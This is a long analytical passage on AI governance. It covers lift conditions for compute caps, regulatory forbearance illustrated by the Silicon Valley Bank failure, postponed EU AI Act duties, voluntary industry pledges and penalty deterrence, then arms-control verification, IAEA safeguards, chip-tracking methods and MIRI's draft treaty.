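The fourth matter to agree on, the condition for lifting a restriction, gets the least attention. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None of them sets criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover a country that wants to leave early.

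Finke imagines an agreement between China and the members of NATO, the Western military alliance, that caps the computation used to train a model. Countries could raise the cap in steps. A good condition for each increase would reflect the real risk, leave countries enough freedom to stay in the agreement, be easy to verify, and have worked in earlier treaties. Finke ranks these aims in that order, but they conflict. A condition that five years have passed is easy to verify but doesn't measure whether AI has become safer. A panel of experts could judge the safety of AI more directly, but governments may not accept its judgement.

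He recommends combining the two. The restriction would last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for developing AI safely. He acknowledges one weakness, that companies confident of an end date could spend the period preparing to race when it arrives.

The cap would also become less restrictive as training methods improved, so countries would have to lower it regularly to keep it equally strict.

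Finke would let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. This is about how long the fastest large data centre took to build, so members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Most of the 86 international agreements he compares it with require longer notice. A short notice period makes joining less risky but leaving easier, and in the game above, restraint weakens when countries expect few further rounds.

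The voting rule matters as much as the condition. NATO has 32 members, so Finke's agreement would have 33. Requiring all of them to agree would let a single government decide the outcome. The most cautious could keep the cap indefinitely if raising it required unanimity, and the most impatient could end it if renewing it did. The Montreal Protocol requires separate majorities among richer and poorer members, which suggests a compromise in which a decision either way would need the support of most members, including both the United States and China.

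## Whether anyone acts when a trigger is crossed

A regulator may fail to act even when all four conditions hold. Suppose a food agency finds a toxin in one company's baby milk. The measurement is reliable, everyone knows who made the milk, the agency can recall a single batch, and neighbouring countries have agreed to do the same. The official in charge may still ask for one more test, because a recall could bankrupt the company and the first result might be wrong.

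Forbearance is a regulator's failure or refusal to apply a response that its own rules call for. It is sometimes sensible, for instance when a company crosses a limit for a day because of a clerical error. But companies that see it often will stop expecting the regulator to enforce the threshold.

### Why regulators hold back

A regulator may lack the legal authority or the staff to act. After Signature Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation reported that 40 per cent of its examiner posts for large banks had been vacant or temporarily filled since 2020. It blamed the vacancies on the cost of living in New York and better pay elsewhere, according to San Jose Inside's *Fed Slams Its Own Oversight of Silicon Valley Bank*. AI regulators also compete for staff with companies that pay far more.

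Regulators may also fear causing the crisis they are supposed to prevent, since a public warning about a weak bank can start a run on it. Industry pressure makes intervening more unpleasant, and a new government can make officials cautious without changing any rules.

Amit Seru (2026), an economist writing in the newspaper *Al Bayan*, traces the delay to what supervisors personally stand to lose. Supervisors who act and turn out to be wrong face angry bankers and politicians. For supervisors who wait, the problem may disappear, or emerge so late that nobody can say who was responsible.

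Invented figures show how this works. An examiner sees a 30 per cent chance that a bank will fail unless she intervenes. Failure would cost the public 100 units and intervention only 5, so waiting has an expected public cost of 30 and she should act. But intervening brings complaints that do 5 points of damage to her career. Waiting does 40 points of damage if the bank fails and investigators blame her, which they would do one time in four:

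0.30 × 0.25 × 40 = 3

So she does better by waiting. She would act if the chance of blame rose above about 42 per cent, or if her employer's protection kept the damage from complaints below 3 points.

### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 its parent company announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of securities. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day and had asked for another $100 billion by the time the Californian authorities closed the bank on 10 March.

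The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, published a review of its own performance seven weeks later. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* shows how much its staff knew:

- **November 2021:** supervisors issue six findings about the bank's liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals, but do not lower its rating.
- **May 2022:** they tell the bank that its risk-management programme "is not effective".
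- **July 2022:** the bank becomes subject to stricter rules and fails its own liquidity stress test, the first of several failures.
- **August 2022:** supervisors downgrade the bank for the first time since at least 2017.
- **November 2022:** they find its interest-rate modelling unreliable and plan another downgrade.
- **February 2023:** staff name the bank in a briefing to the Federal Reserve Board as an example of a large firm with significant risks.
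- **10 March 2023:** the bank fails. Supervisors have spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement and have not delivered it.

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, reports that the February briefing put the bank's losses on bonds it had not yet sold at 110 per cent of its capital as of the previous autumn.

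One of these events, the shortfall in the stress test, violated the liquidity regulation, so supervisors should have required the bank to take immediate action. Instead, about eight months before the bank failed, they accepted its description of the shortfall as "operational".

### Higher thresholds and slow escalation

Silicon Valley Bank also came under close supervision late. A 2018 law raised the threshold at which strict standards automatically applied from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, and let the Federal Reserve apply them to banks with at least $100 billion. In July 2018 the Federal Reserve raised its own threshold for heightened supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion. The bank had just over $50 billion at the start of that year, so the change delayed its heightened supervision by at least three years.

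The bank crossed the new line in 2021 but had long transition periods, and supervisors would first have stress-tested it in 2024. The reviewers calculated that under the old rules the bank would have been about 9 per cent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17 per cent short in February 2023. They conceded that the bank might have limited its growth to avoid those rules. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* adds that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

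The inspector general's figures for supervisors' working hours show the effect on the ground. The last column divides them by the bank's approximate assets.

| Year | Assets | Hours spent on supervision | Hours per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | almost $70 billion | 7,919 | about 113 |
| 2020 | over $100 billion | 6,872 | under 69 |
| 2022 | about $212 billion | 24,719 | about 117 |

Supervisors more than tripled their hours between 2019 and 2022, but this only kept pace with the bank's growth. Before the bank crossed the threshold, the recommended split of hours came from a model designed for banks with less than $10 billion in assets. The recommendation for 2020 was 2,880 hours on the risk that borrowers would not repay and 50 on liquidity, the weakness that later caused the run. Some examiners thought they could depart from the model, while others thought they had to follow it.

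Several things then slowed escalation. The new team inherited a satisfactory rating and hesitated to overturn it so soon. The San Francisco branch could change ratings itself, but in practice it sought agreement from the Board's staff in Washington, whose approval it needed for formal enforcement against a bank of this size. Examiners also kept collecting evidence, and they seemed to want to wait for a wider review planned for 2023 before escalating on liquidity.

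Staff also told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, though no written policy required this. In 2021 staff told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement on its information technology, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

### The dispute over who was to blame

Staff who had not supervised the bank wrote the review in under seven weeks. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) warns that the staff had the benefit of hindsight and that a longer review might lead to different conclusions.

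Critics objected most to blaming the 2018 law. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* argues that inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest-rate rises were more to blame. Another critic argued in testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors already had considerable powers but focused on management practices instead of the core financial risks.

A second review, by the consulting firm Starling, supports parts of this criticism. Michelle Bowman, who now heads supervision at the Federal Reserve, announced its preliminary findings in September 2026. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that Fed staff knew or should have known of the bank's main weaknesses by March 2022. The review attributed the delays in acting to unclear decision-making authority and a "culture of risk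 aversion", in which some staff thought it safer not to act unless they were certain. It found that the 2018 changes had not caused the delays.

Bowman said in October that none of the 54 findings supervisors had issued since 2019 addressed the core interest-rate and liquidity risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. The first review does list findings on liquidity and interest rates, but these probably concerned the bank's models and plans, not its bonds and uninsured deposits.

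The second review also has a credibility problem. In a February letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators complained that Bowman had voted for the deregulation in question. Randal Quarles, who led supervision at the Federal Reserve when it made the changes, has done work for Starling, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the aim as finding shortcomings without assigning blame, but the full report was still unpublished when Bowman announced the findings.

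The two accounts disagree less than the politicians do. The higher thresholds help explain why supervisors did not look closely until 2021. They do much less to explain why staff who could see the problems in 2022 took so long to act. Both reviews found that these staff acted too late.

### Europe's postponed duties

A legislature that postpones a duty can have much the same effect as a regulator that chooses not to enforce it. The EU's AI Act was originally due to apply its rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed the first set by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

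The official reason was that Europe wasn't ready. The Act states duties in general terms, such as adequate accuracy and human oversight, and relies on technical standards to turn them into requirements an engineer can check. The European standards bodies were supposed to finish these standards in 2025 but fell behind. Many member states had also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming enforcement authorities. Companies would therefore have had to guess what compliance meant, and some countries would have had no designated authority to correct them.

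Companies had also lobbied for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause, and civil liberties groups saw the postponement as a concession to them. The explanations based on lobbying and on unfinished standards can both be true, because the unfinished standards gave companies a good argument for a delay they already wanted.

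The European Commission first proposed that the duties should begin once the standards were ready, or on the new dates at the latest. This would have rewarded delay, since companies' own experts help write the standards. The final law avoids that problem by fixing the dates, but the standards could still be late again. If they are, legislators will face the same argument for postponement in 2027.

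### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Companies can also change a commitment before it becomes hard to keep. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer hold back on its own if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. The new policy relies more on published plans for safety work and regular risk reports.

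Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones would set the pace of development. It also said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to make rules, and that a single company could not build some of the strongest safeguards.

One objection to the new condition is that rivals existed in 2023 too. A promise to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing would hurt the developer, and the new condition removes the promise in exactly that case. Painter of METR worried that without firm thresholds, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm.

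Some critics go further and think it was a mistake to seek such promises at all. They think AI safety specialists should have pressed for laws that slow development directly, such as liability for harm or licences to train models, because nobody has worked out how to make a capability evaluation trigger a government response. Defenders answer that there was too little political will to slow AI by any method, and that demands for an immediate pause achieved even less. They add that the promises made testing and safeguards normal practice, and that California's law and the EU's Code of Practice adopted parts of the idea.

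The defenders have a good case on testing and reporting, which a company can keep doing without falling far behind its competitors. The evidence on pauses favours the critics, because the company best known for promising to pause concluded that it could not keep that promise on its own.

### Voluntary promises and binding duties

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, relies on such promises. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is not legally enforceable. Tam contrasts this largely voluntary federal approach with the state laws, and notes that bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports and testing before release.

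Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, treats a company as accountable if outsiders can observe what it does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. Under such an accord, an outside auditor could meet the first condition and perhaps part of the second, but no body could impose consequences. In Rost's ratings, which are one person's judgement, the US Food and Drug Administration's control of AI medical devices is strong on accountability because the agency has all three powers and can recall a device.

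Earlier promises have a mixed record. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises from 2023, using what each company had disclosed. The average score was just over 50 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protected its weights but published no details would also score badly, so the study measures evidence of compliance more than compliance itself. But regulators can't rely much on a promise if nobody can check whether the company kept it.

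Voluntary promises do have the advantage of speed. OpenAI's 2026 pauses began without any new law or court order. Promises can also become partly binding. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and can fine those that don't. However, a developer can withdraw a promise without penalty by rewriting its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

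### When a penalty deters

A binding duty deters a company that thinks only of money when the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. The Silicon Valley Bank case shows that the calculation has to include the chance that the regulator acts on what it finds:

chance of detection × chance that the regulator acts × penalty > gain

New York's penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

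The table converts these maximum fines into the time a company needs to earn the same amount in sales. The first row uses the revenue above which New York's penalties apply. The others use low and high revenue estimates for a hypothetical leading developer, because outsiders often know a private company's revenue only roughly.

| Yearly revenue | New York, first violation | New York, later violation | EU maximum |
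|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 18 hours | 2.2 days | 11 days or slightly more |
| $20 billion | 26 minutes | 1.3 hours | 11 days |
| $40 billion | 13 minutes | 39 minutes | 11 days |

Suppose the leading developer could gain $100 million by releasing a model a month early without a required safeguard. New York's $3 million penalty would not deter the developer, even if it were certain to pay.

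The EU's maximum fine would be $600 million on the low revenue estimate and $1.2 billion on the high one. If the regulator had a 50 per cent chance of detecting the violation and a 20 per cent chance of then acting, the company would have a 10 per cent chance of paying. The expected fine would be $60 million or $120 million, which would deter the company only if the high estimate were right. Doubling the regulator's chance of acting to 40 per cent would have the same effect as doubling the fine. It would raise the expected fine to $120 million or $240 million, enough to deter the company on either estimate.

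These figures make the law look stronger than it is, because regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. But they also leave out lost customers, lawsuits and reputational damage. New York's fines can still deter small violations. If hiding an incident saved a company $200,000, a 20 per cent chance of a $1 million fine would cancel the gain on average, and at any higher chance the company would expect to lose money by hiding it.

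### Automatic responses and discretion

The usual remedy for forbearance is to make the response automatic. The examiner in the earlier example would then have no decision to defend, and bankers would have nobody to lobby. If failing the stress test had automatically triggered restrictions, Silicon Valley Bank would have faced them in July 2022.

Automatic rules fail when they depend on the wrong measure, as prompt corrective action did by relying on bank capital. It would have done little at Silicon Valley Bank, whose holding company still had the highest possible capital rating in August 2022. Rules can also fail when staff treat a formula as an order, as they did with the model that recommended spending 50 hours on liquidity.

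Mandatory responses also give firms more reason to manipulate the measure. In April 2022 the bank was breaching its own limit on interest-rate risk, so it changed its assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits, without reducing the risk. An AI developer facing an automatic halt would have a similar reason to choose an easier test.

Seru suggests a compromise in which software analyses everything supervisors have collected and flags any serious deterioration. Supervisors could still wait, but they would have to explain why. He also wants the Federal Reserve to accept occasional mistakes and protect supervisors who make reasonable decisions. In the earlier example, the examiner would be more likely to be blamed for waiting under the first change, and complaints would do the examiner less harm under the second. The proposal is untested, and staff who receive too many alerts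 may learn to write the same excuse each time.

An AI regulator could apply the same idea to control measures. If a model crossed a threshold in a capability evaluation, the developer would have to block the dangerous function for two weeks, unless a named official lifted the block and published the reasons. This approach suits narrow, easily reversed measures, because a false alarm does limited damage. An order to withdraw a whole model would still need a human decision, but the law could set a deadline for that decision.

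No design removes forbearance completely, because legislators can postpone or repeal an automatic rule. But they have to vote publicly to do so, whereas the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank could let months pass without anyone outside knowing they had a decision to make.

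## States that build, use and regulate AI

Governments build, use and regulate AI, and measures that work on a company often fail on a state. Unlike a company, a state can change the law it breaks, or exempt its own armed forces from the start. A fine on a ministry mostly moves public money from one account to another. States may also gain more from secrecy than companies do, because a rival can't prepare for a weapon it doesn't know about.

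The EU's AI Act is more lenient with the public sector than with companies. A company that uses a banned kind of AI faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for an EU institution is €1.5 million, and each member state decides how far regulators may fine its public bodies. No authority can fine the United States or China for how their militaries use AI.

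### Security exemptions in AI law

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor does the work. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the law of armed conflict already governs how armies fight.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company sells software for spotting vehicles in aerial photographs only to an army, the company has no duties under the Act. If it also sells the software to the police, the software must comply, although the army's use remains exempt.

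The frontier AI laws in California and New York place duties on developers and contain little about government use. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and developers may black out parts of their published documents to protect national security. A company that sells a model to the US military therefore still has its ordinary duties, but it doesn't have to count harm that lawful federal use might cause as a catastrophic risk. California could do little if a federal laboratory trained its own frontier model, because the US Constitution prevents states from regulating the federal government directly.

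Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a public report on the tests a military system failed would help an enemy. In a democracy, legislators and auditors with security clearance can examine the system instead. Rival countries don't give each other that access, so a government that wants to check whether a rival is keeping a promise has to rely on spies and satellites, or persuade the rival to admit inspectors.

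### Why inspections can prevent an agreement

In the two-country game described earlier, restraint was stable only if each side had a good enough chance of catching the other cheating. Countries could raise that chance by admitting inspectors, and both would save the cost of an arms race, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may be too dangerous for the other, because an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack it.

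Their mathematical model has two countries. B could arm in secret, and A tries to detect it. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, B keeps to a deal if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that A catches an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates, which A can take away as punishment. G is what B gains by getting the new weapon instead of being punished, and k is the cost of trying.

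In an invented example, λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. The right side is then 5 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so A must catch at least 44 per cent of secret efforts. If the weapon is more valuable, so that G is 100, the figure rises to 89 per cent.

The level of inspection also has an upper limit. Suppose that any inspection catching more than 60 per cent of efforts would also show A where B's air defences are weak, and A would then rather attack than keep the deal. The countries can agree to limit the first weapon, because any level of inspection between 44 and 60 per cent satisfies both. No level works for the second weapon, even if B never intended to cheat. In the model, the countries could always reach a deal if inspectors could learn only whether B was complying, however tempting the weapon was.

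### Palaces, battleships and missiles

One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The most bitter disputes concerned the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes, which also protected him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons to hide, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

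Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, so ordinary spying was enough to check the limit. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked a limit on aircraft. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how little war material it had.

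The United States and the Soviet Union later found a way around the problem for medium-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised they couldn't accept this at their own secret sites. In the second round of talks, they designed a sensor for a missile factory's exit that showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that inspections would embarrass their generals more than they would weaken the country. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

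These cases are convincing evidence that the trade-off is one cause of failure, but they don't show how often it is the main one. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in the three settings account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this figure doesn't measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused. They also think Iraq would have accepted full inspection, and avoided the war, if inspection had not threatened the regime. This is hard to know, because overthrowing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998.

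The Soviet change of mind suggests that politics can alter how dangerous inspections seem. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* summarises a 2026 book in which Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control between adversaries possible.

### Where AI falls among dual-use technologies

Some technologies are much easier to inspect than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) sort them by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armies and the economy use them. A technology that looks the same in military and civilian use needs closer inspection. If it is also widely used, inspectors who check one site learn about many other things.

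They assessed 24 military technologies, some of them in more than one period, which gave 29 cases. The table shows their four groups.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles since 1970 | Modest prospects, as with warships, which countries can mostly check through their own intelligence |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Modest prospects, as with nuclear technology, where countries accept close inspection | The "dead zone", which includes cyber weapons, drones and modern spacecraft |

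Spacecraft went from being among the easiest technologies to control by treaty to being among the hardest. In the 1960s satellites did only a few jobs, and American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 could ban nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. By the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle listed as an anti-satellite weapon, and the Americans had no good way to prove that it wasn't one. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

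Of the five technologies in the dead zone, only biological weapons are limited by a treaty, and that treaty has serious verification problems. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same group. A military AI system may look just like a civilian one unless inspectors can study its inner workings, and a government that allowed such inspections could expose many other military and commercial systems.

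This forecast is not one of Coe and Vaynman's 29 cases, and AI would not have qualified as one because they excluded technologies that only improve other weapons. They also assume that an agreement would restrict military AI but not civilian AI. If an agreement limited all large training runs, inspectors would not need to tell the two apart. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1930s, when the powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. That ban would have been easy to check but ruinously expensive, and a limit on all advanced AI would also sacrifice civilian benefits.

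Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments restrict conduct instead of possession, since others can often see what a state does with a technology even if they can't see what it owns. The understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi on human involvement in military operations is a rule of this kind. But others learn of a violation only after it happens.

### How nuclear safeguards work

People who want international controls on AI often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the agency check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

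The country first declares all its nuclear material and the places that hold it. Each facility then keeps accounts, much as a shop keeps track of stock:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

A plant might begin the year with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receive 900, ship out 850 and end with 441, leaving nine kilograms missing. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements and use cameras and seals to make sure nobody moves material between visits.

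The agency judges a discrepancy against the "significant quantity", which is roughly enough material to make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The missing nine kilograms would therefore be alarming. The agency aims to detect such a loss within a month if the plutonium or highly enriched uranium has not yet been used in a reactor.

Accounting works less well at very large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the error could be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors there rely more on cameras, seals and checks on the equipment.

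States accepted all this partly because nuclear technology has few uses. Vaynman and Volpe describe how West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear companies. But a tour of a reactor reveals little about tanks or aircraft, and inspections let West Germany show Moscow that it wasn't building a bomb.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

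Iraq had joined the treaty, and before 1991 inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and found no significant amount of material missing. But Iraq was also trying to enrich uranium at undeclared sites, including other buildings at the same nuclear centre. The inspectors checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct, but had little power to find out whether it was complete. The programme came to light after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council imposed much tougher inspections. In June 1991 an inspection team photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site.

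The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that more than 140 countries have since brought into force. It widened the system in several ways:

- countries also declare uranium mines, enrichment research, factories that make centrifuge parts and every building on a nuclear site;
- inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or with two hours' notice for other buildings on a site they are already inspecting;
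- inspectors can wipe surfaces with cloths and look for traces of undeclared work;
- the country can shield commercial or military secrets from view, as long as inspectors can still settle their question.

The last provision is a practical response to the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. They see the same compromise in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which gave inspectors thorough access to reactors and enrichment plants but not to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

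Even a successful inspection doesn't force a state to comply. In 1992 samples from North Korea suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The International Atomic Energy Agency asked to see two more sites, and North Korea refused. The agency referred the matter to the Security Council, but North Korea went on to test its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections only at civilian facilities they choose to offer. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, conclude that the IAEA model applies mostly to regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted anything as intrusive. The INF Treaty is a partial exception, because the Americans and Soviets inspected each other's missile sites, but both still had plenty of other missiles.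 Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

### How countries could check limits on AI

An AI agreement between the United States and China would have to bind the kind of states that have avoided close inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how each country could check the other's data centres when either might use the full resources of its government to cheat. Inspectors would first find the AI chips, then make sure nobody used them for a forbidden training run.

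Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites, but the chips all come from a short supply chain that inspectors can watch. This also addresses the weakness that Iraq exposed, because inspectors could compare each country's declaration with factory records.

The table sorts the main methods by how close they are to use, based largely on Scher and Thiergart's assessments.

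| Method | What it would show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Declared chips have stayed in place | Could start now, if governments grant access |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Secret projects and hidden research | In use in other fields |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where a chip is | Prototype, not yet secure against a state |
| Protected computing areas inside chips | Testers are examining the right model | On sale, but possibly not secure against a state |
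| Slow outside connections for groups of chips | The chips can't join a large training run | Idea that needs only small changes to existing equipment |
| Secure processor attached to each chip | The chip is doing the declared work | Idea; one version might take under two years to design and test |
| Repeating part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust | The declaration is accurate | Idea; no such data centre exists |
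| An AI inspector that both sides trust | Complicated facts, without revealing secrets | Idea that depends on further progress in AI |

Location signals rely on the speed of light. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply. If the reply takes four thousandths of a second, the signal can't have travelled more than 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can make a chip seem farther away, but not closer. By December 2025 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had built optional software that works in a similar way. The main weakness is that anyone who extracts the secret digital key that identifies the chip can have another machine answer from the permitted place.

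Limiting the speed of chips' connections can hinder training across sites while still letting people use a model. Chips that answer questions mostly send out text, while chips at different sites that train a model together have to exchange huge files of corrections. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one set of corrections at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes. Sending it over a link limited to one megabyte a second would take more than two days, and training needs many thousands of such exchanges. The same link could easily carry text for thousands of users. However, if developers learned to compress the corrections a hundredfold, each exchange would take only 33 minutes, so inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit.

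Like the sensor at the missile factory, a secure processor could confirm that a chip complied with the rules without revealing the model or the user's data. It therefore offers the best chance of easing the trade-off between transparency and security. But both governments would have to trust its design, and each would suspect the other of hiding a backdoor in it.

Until the technology for verification is ready, Scher and Thiergart would rely on more physical access. They consider verification feasible even at short notice if governments want it badly enough. Coe and Vaynman's cases suggest that talks would stall over this access, because an inspector who walks through a data centre may learn where to aim a missile, or get close enough to the machines to help steal a model. Secrecy matters even more for cyber weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that a list of a country's digital weapons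 helps its rivals block them, whereas shells are just as explosive after they have been counted.

Interviews can uncover secrets that examining chips can't, such as a better training method. A defector exposed much of what Iraq was still hiding in the 1990s. But states have great power over their own scientists. When the Security Council gave inspectors the right to private interviews in Iraq in 2002, many scientists insisted on a witness or a tape recorder.

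### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed treaty proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a full draft text. The United States and China would lead the agreement through a joint council and press other countries to join.

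The draft treats a training run according to the number of operations it uses:

- below 10^22, anyone may train without permission;
- from 10^22 to 10^24, the developer needs approval and inspectors monitor the run;
- above 10^24, nobody may train.

The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's for frontier models. It would forbid a new training run on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models. The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier, and would use interviews and whistleblowers to help enforce that ban. Members could impose sanctions on non-members and, if necessary, disrupt their projects.

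Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 chips would pass 10^22 operations in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10^24. Sixty groups with 16 chips each could reach 10^24 together in a month. The limit is therefore useful only if inspectors can also find chips hidden in small batches.

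The low threshold also requires very accurate accounting. At the same speed, a data centre with 100,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year. If inspectors couldn't account for 1 per cent of those operations, the gap could hide 12 forbidden runs. With a threshold of 10^26, the same gap would be enough for only an eighth of a run. Scher and colleagues prefer a low limit because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs, but a lower limit is harder to check.

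They acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, end the American lead, cost industry a great deal, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors and helping authoritarian governments. They also accept that the political will for it does not exist, and propose building up to it in stages. They argue that a partial halt would only buy time. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the rules elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

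The case for accepting these burdens rests on the belief that superintelligence could cause human extinction and that nobody is on course to make it safe. A government that rates this danger much lower has little reason to sign. It might still want a register of chips so that a halt remains possible later.

### Whether the nuclear comparison holds

Critics think plans like this borrow too much from nuclear controls. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons. AI has uses throughout the economy and is not itself a weapon. It has no scarce ingredient comparable to plutonium or enriched uranium. Its military value rises gradually with performance, whereas even one crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position. The essay recommends working through existing bodies that set standards for particular industries, such as the International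 Civil Aviation Organization.

Those who think governments can control the ingredients of AI usually point to advanced chips, which only a few firms can make. Nvidia dominates their design, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Chips are also physical objects, so governments can count them and stop them at a border, whereas algorithms and data are easy to copy.

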